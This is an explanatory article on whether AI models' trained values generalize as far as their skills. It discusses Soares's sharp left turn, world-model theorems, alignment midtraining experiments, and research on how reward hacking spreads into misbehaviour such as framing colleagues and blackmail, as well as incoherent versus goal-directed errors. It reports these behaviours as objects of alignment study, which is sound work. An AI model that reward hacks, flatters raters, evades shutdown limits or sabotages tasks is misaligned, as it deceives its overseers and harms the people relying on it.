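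The claim that trained values don't extend as far as trained skills can mean that skills keep working in a wider range of situations than values do. It can also mean that developers who train for both usually get the skills they wanted but not the values, because some other goal did just as well in training. Testing either reading requires measuring both what the model can do and what it tries to do in the same new situations.

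### Soares's argument

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a well-known case for the claim in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects some AI system to generalize far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, and expects its alignment to fail at about the same time. He calls this the sharp left turn. The system wouldn't need to rewrite itself for this to happen, since humans far outperform chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own brains.

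According to this argument, many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and plan well, much as sums about apples and sums about money teach the same arithmetic. Soares calls good thinking an "attractor well" because training tends to pull systems toward it from many directions. But the same good thinking serves almost any goal, so nothing comparable pulls a system's goal toward what the developers wanted. Trained limits, such as letting people shut the system down, are also at risk, because a system that pursues its goal well has a reason to get around any habit that interferes with it.

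Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them hunger and a desire for sex rather than a desire to pass on genes. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms to prevent it. A commenter on the essay objected that the human example doesn't show which alignment methods would fail and which would succeed by doing something evolution couldn't. Soares accepts that developers, unlike natural selection, can foresee problems and adjust their training, but he doesn't think current proposals make enough use of this advantage.

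The same commenter also questioned the link between thinking well and getting around limits. They argued that an AI might become excellent at science well before it becomes good at pursuing a goal against resistance, even if the two abilities have something in common. This objection seems right, but it doesn't show how long developers would have to use a system's scientific skill safely before the second ability caught up.

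Soares also says that a language model answering moral questions as well as other questions would not change his mind, because he expects the failure only after skills start to extend much further. He would give more weight to a better technical understanding of intelligence, or to systems passing major thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He admits that sceptics are therefore likely to stay sceptical until it is too late. Experiments on present models also cannot refute his whole argument, although they can provide evidence about parts of it.

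### Whether the world corrects skills

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire, explains why skills might extend further than values. Suppose a model learns in training the false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with 2. When it later designs a bridge, the rule produces a wrong number, the simulated bridge fails in a storm, and the model looks for the error. Now suppose the model learned to be nice but also to make people depend on it. Nothing in the world fails as a result. If the model notices this desire, its existing values determine whether it tries to remove it.

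The essay adds that a model can gain skills even from badly designed training. A developer who meant to train a model on weather records but used the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake would still get a more knowledgeable model. But an equally large mistake in the data meant to teach values would probably teach values other than the intended ones.

The essay starts from the observation that a model that acts smart in training usually acts fairly smart elsewhere. Many of the networks trained on narrow planning problems did not carry their skill over in this way, including the maze network DT-Net and the Blocksworld model trained on random walks. Neither could try a plan, see it fail and work out why, so the argument applies mainly to systems that can do this.

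Even for those systems, correction depends on the task. A coding agent gets feedback within seconds when its program crashes, but a model that scores philosophical arguments may never get feedback showing that its scores are poor. METR found that models did worse than people at scoring such arguments. Skills that nobody can check quickly get little correction, much as values do.

### What a competent agent must know

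Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) made part of Soares's picture precise in *General agents contain world models*. They proved that an agent that can achieve a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that an observer can recover that model from the agent's choices.

The environment in the theorem has finitely many states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Taking an action in one state leads to another with a fixed probability P. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The observer can then estimate every P with an error of at most

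√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent that can handle 51 subgoals, and at most 0.01 for one that can handle 5,001. For an agent that succeeds half as often as a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 if it can handle 101 subgoals.

The method works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose pushing a stiff door opens it with some unknown probability. The observer tells the agent to make the door open either at most 30 times in 100 pushes or more than 30 times, and the agent must commit to one of these with its first move. A competent agent commits to the more likely outcome. The observer repeats this with other numbers to find the one at which the agent switches. That number divided by 100 is close to the true probability.

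Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain such a model, even if it achieves them perfectly. They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the whole state and to less general agents.

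This helps explain why skill can carry over from one goal to another, since the same probabilities apply whatever the agent is trying to do. It helps much less in predicting how far a skill will extend. The theorem assumes that the agent is already competent at goals with n subgoals, so it can't be used to predict whether an agent that can handle ten subgoals can handle a hundred. It also covers only new goals in a familiar environment, and Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments takes further causal knowledge. An agent also may not use everything it knows. For example, the Blocksworld models' activations still showed which moves were legal on problems that the models failed to solve.

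The theorem does not constrain the agent's own goal. The agent receives each goal from outside, and the observer has to know the goal to interpret the agent's choices. Knowing how often the door opens is equally useful to an agent that wants it open and one that wants it shut. To infer an unknown goal, an observer needs the agent's behaviour and a model of the environment, and usually needs to see the agent in several environments. This matches Soares's description of the goal as a free parameter. Competence does not rule out a bad goal, but the theorem doesn't show that training will produce one.

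### Whether values are easier to learn than skills

Many goals would produce the same behaviour in training, so the goal a model learns depends on its inductive biases. Critics of Soares think these biases favour human values in language models, which learn from an enormous amount of text about what people want before anyone trains them to behave well.

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the opposite of Soares's claim. Developers often train a reward model to predict how people would rate a response, then train the language model to earn high predicted ratings. The reward model is often just a small addition to a language model, which suggests that judging outcomes is easy for a system that already understands the world. Judging also seems easier than doing. Checking a proof usually takes less work than finding one, and young children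 know what they want long before they can get it. Uncertainty about whether an outcome is good is also easier to handle than uncertainty about how to act, because a system can simply assume that a doubtful outcome is bad.

These are good reasons to expect models to know what people value, but a model could know this without sharing those values, just as a con artist knows what the victim wants. Millidge's argument works only if the model's judgement of outcomes controls its actions.

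Some designs might make trained values extend as far as trained skills. Another commenter on *A central AI alignment problem* pointed out that evolution selected behaviour directly, whereas an AI can have a separate world model, reward function and plan. Such a system can check a plan against its reward function in any situation its world model can represent. The commenter thought this would help alignment carry over to new situations, but not nearly enough, because human preferences are complex and the data about them may contain systematic errors. Ordinary language models don't separate these parts so cleanly. Millidge accepts that it is unclear how to instil values in the parts of a system that act without planning, and that a system trained hard against a reward model may find and exploit the reward model's flaws.

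According to the Goodfire essay, the intended values probably wouldn't score best even on the training data. If the people rating a model's answers sometimes prefer flattery to honesty, an honest model will score slightly worse than one that flatters them when that raises its score. Training would then favour the wrong goal from the beginning, so the problem would not be a failure to generalize. Pretraining on human text doesn't prevent this, because a model can use its knowledge of human values to earn high ratings.

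The two sides also tend to assume different amounts of supervision. If people review an AI's work at every stage, they can correct it when a new option comes up, even if they lack its skills, just as someone who could never forge a banknote can still object to forgery. A system that makes discoveries on its own and builds on them may create situations that nobody thought to train it for. Humans have done this. Their brains are much the same as they were 100,000 years ago, but they now live among video games and contraceptives. The monster gridworld agent did it on a small scale when it destroyed all the monsters. Millidge's optimism is much easier to accept for supervised systems, and nearly all the experiments so far are on such systems.

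### Training on stories about AI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested how far values taught by one method extend beyond their training. Language models are trained on many stories about AI systems that turn against people, and some researchers worry that models learn from these stories how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice and colleagues had already found that training on invented documents about misaligned AI increased misbehaviour, while documents about aligned AI reduced it.

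OpenAI took a model about the size of its o4-mini that had finished pretraining and made three versions. It trained one on 230,000 documents in which an AI faces a choice and does the right thing, and another on the same number in which the AI does the wrong thing. The third skipped this stage, called midtraining. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

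The researchers then tested the models in three kinds of situation:

| Test | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | choosing what an AI should do in a situation like those in the documents | good-AI documents best, no documents second, bad-AI documents worst |
| Chat | replying to a person whose decision threatens to replace the model | little consistent difference between the two kinds of documents; both at least as good as no documents |
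| Agentic tasks | coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating | no significant difference on average |

The differences were already smaller on multiple-choice questions from an AI safety textbook, which resembled the documents slightly less. In chat, the two models differed on only two of the tests. The model trained on good-AI documents did better on a blackmail test, and the model trained on bad-AI documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI alignment may have made the subject more noticeable to both models, whether the stories ended well or badly.

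The midtraining still affected the multiple-choice answers after the later training, so it had not simply worn off by the time of the tests. Its effect did not extend far, but this doesn't show that values extend less far than skills. OpenAI tested the three versions' skill on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and on CodeForces programming problems. They scored about the same on both, which rules out a difference in general ability as an explanation. These tests don't measure whether a skill taught through a similar number of documents would have carried over to the agentic tasks. Reading 340 million tokens of stories might be a weak way to teach a model anything it must later do with tools.

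A different kind of midtraining seems to generalise further. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents that discuss a model's specification, which states how its developers want it to behave, and then on examples of aligned behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. The method also substantially reduced misbehaviour in agentic tests.

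The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Li and colleagues trained their models on examples of aligned behaviour after the documents, while OpenAI's models went straight from the stories to training on mathematics and code. Documents may have little effect alone but influence what a model learns from later examples, as earlier training did for Brown and Young's maze agents. Either way, OpenAI tested only one method, so its result is weak evidence about trained values in general.

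### When cheating spreads

Unwanted dispositions can extend far beyond the tasks on which a model learned them. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how developers score a task, without doing the task as intended. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack while training on real coding tasks also misbehaved on unrelated tests.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Their models often learned to cheat on coding problems, but the misbehaviour spread much less consistently than in Anthropic's report. One of the worst, a 7-billion-parameter model, misbehaved an average of 12.8% of the time across all the tests. Most of this came from one test where it could frame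 a colleague, which it did 65% of the time. A second run of the same model did so 39% of the time.

Some of the increase had causes other than learning to cheat. When the researchers trained models in the same way but without opportunities to cheat, the seven-billion-parameter model still became slightly more prone to misbehaviour. In two larger models, misbehaviour rose after they read documents describing the cheats but before they could use them, which Anthropic had not seen. A 32-billion-parameter model did misbehave significantly more when it learned to cheat, so the effect is real, but it depends on the model and the test.

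*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a clearer link between cheating and misalignment. Misalignment rose when models began to cheat, and it did not rise in runs where they never learned to. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, models still cheated but scored about as well on alignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

The same rewarded behaviour therefore led to different dispositions in other situations. Cheating fits both "break rules when it pays" and "do what this unusual task allows", and the prompt seems to have affected which the model learned. *Shallow Beliefs* also used invented documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model expressed this belief even when challenged, but this training did not protect it as the prompts had.

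This evidence contradicts the idea that training only affects behaviour in situations like the training tasks, and if bad dispositions can spread, good ones might too. But developers who were trying to make a model better at programming sometimes got one that framed its colleagues, which is the kind of result Soares expects. The evidence doesn't show that the disposition spread further than the skill, because the tests measure what a model chooses to do more than what it is able to do. They can't show how much of its improvement in coding carried over to the same situations.

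### Wrong goals and inconsistent errors

Even when a model fails in a new situation, the failure need not come from a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' errors look like the consistent pursuit of something unintended or like a mess that serves no goal. They gave each model the same problem at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

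error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. A model that always picks the same wrong option has bias but no variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Problems that need long reasoning are also harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same problem. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate.

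Larger models were only sometimes more coherent. On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as incoherent or more so, though that trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to follow it reliably over many steps, which is the opposite of the order Soares predicted. However, the training data came from a program with a single clear objective, so the experiment had little of the ambiguity that his argument depends on.

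RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that incoherence is a ratio, variance divided by error. A model with tiny bias and slightly less tiny variance would count as highly incoherent, but that wouldn't rule out a harmful goal. Suppose a model's code fails one test in a fraction q of attempts. Then the error is q, bias² is q² and variance is q(1 − q), so the incoherence is 1 − q. A model that fails every time has an incoherence of 0, while one that fails once in a hundred attempts has an incoherence of 99%, even if that failure is deliberate sabotage.

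Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied that such a model would still be much less worrying, because its unintended goal would not stay the same across copies or over time. That is a good reply about plans that many copies have to carry out together, but it is less reassuring about irreversible actions that a single copy can take. In the discussion of RobertM's post, a commenter who was apparently also a co-author agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment.

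The ratio doesn't account for the main result. Models were less accurate on the problems with longer reasoning, and in the one-test example more failures mean less incoherence. The result therefore seems to reflect a real change, in which errors tend to repeat on short problems and vary on long ones. This is consistent with small mistakes building up over many steps.

Hägele and colleagues measured accuracy and incoherence in the same runs, so unlike the midtraining study, they have a measure of skill in the situations where behaviour changed. But most of their tests can't reveal a wrong goal, because a model that answers a chemistry question incorrectly has probably made a mistake rather than pursued a different goal. They believe their tasks rewarded the right things, and they expect consistent errors to dominate in capable models when the training objective is wrong. The study is good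 evidence about how models fail when they are trying to do the task, but much weaker evidence about what happens when training has taught them to try to do something else.

### Measuring skills and values together

The CoinRun experiment could separate skill from goal because each test level contained both obstacles and a coin. Studies of language models rarely have a test that separates the two so clearly. *Selective Generalization* comes closer by measuring both capabilities and alignment after further training. It reports a consistent trade-off between them, and finds that adding alignment examples to the training data was not enough to solve it. This shows that training for one can damage the other, but it doesn't compare how far each extends beyond training.

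A direct comparison would change one property of the problems at a time. *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that how far and in what way a situation falls outside the training distribution matters more than whether it falls outside at all. OpenAI's agentic tests differed from its midtraining documents in length, format and the use of tools, so we can't tell which of these differences made the effect vanish.

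Researchers could train an agent on short coding tasks that also teach it to leave certain files alone, then test it on longer ones. At each length, they would record how often the agent finishes when it has no reason to touch the files, and how often it leaves them alone when changing them would make the task easier. If the first rate stayed steady up to eight-hour tasks but the second fell on tasks longer than two hours, the agent's skill would have extended further than its adherence to the rule, at least for that agent and that rule. Researchers would also need to check separately that the agent still remembered the rule after eight hours, because forgetting it would be a failure of skill.
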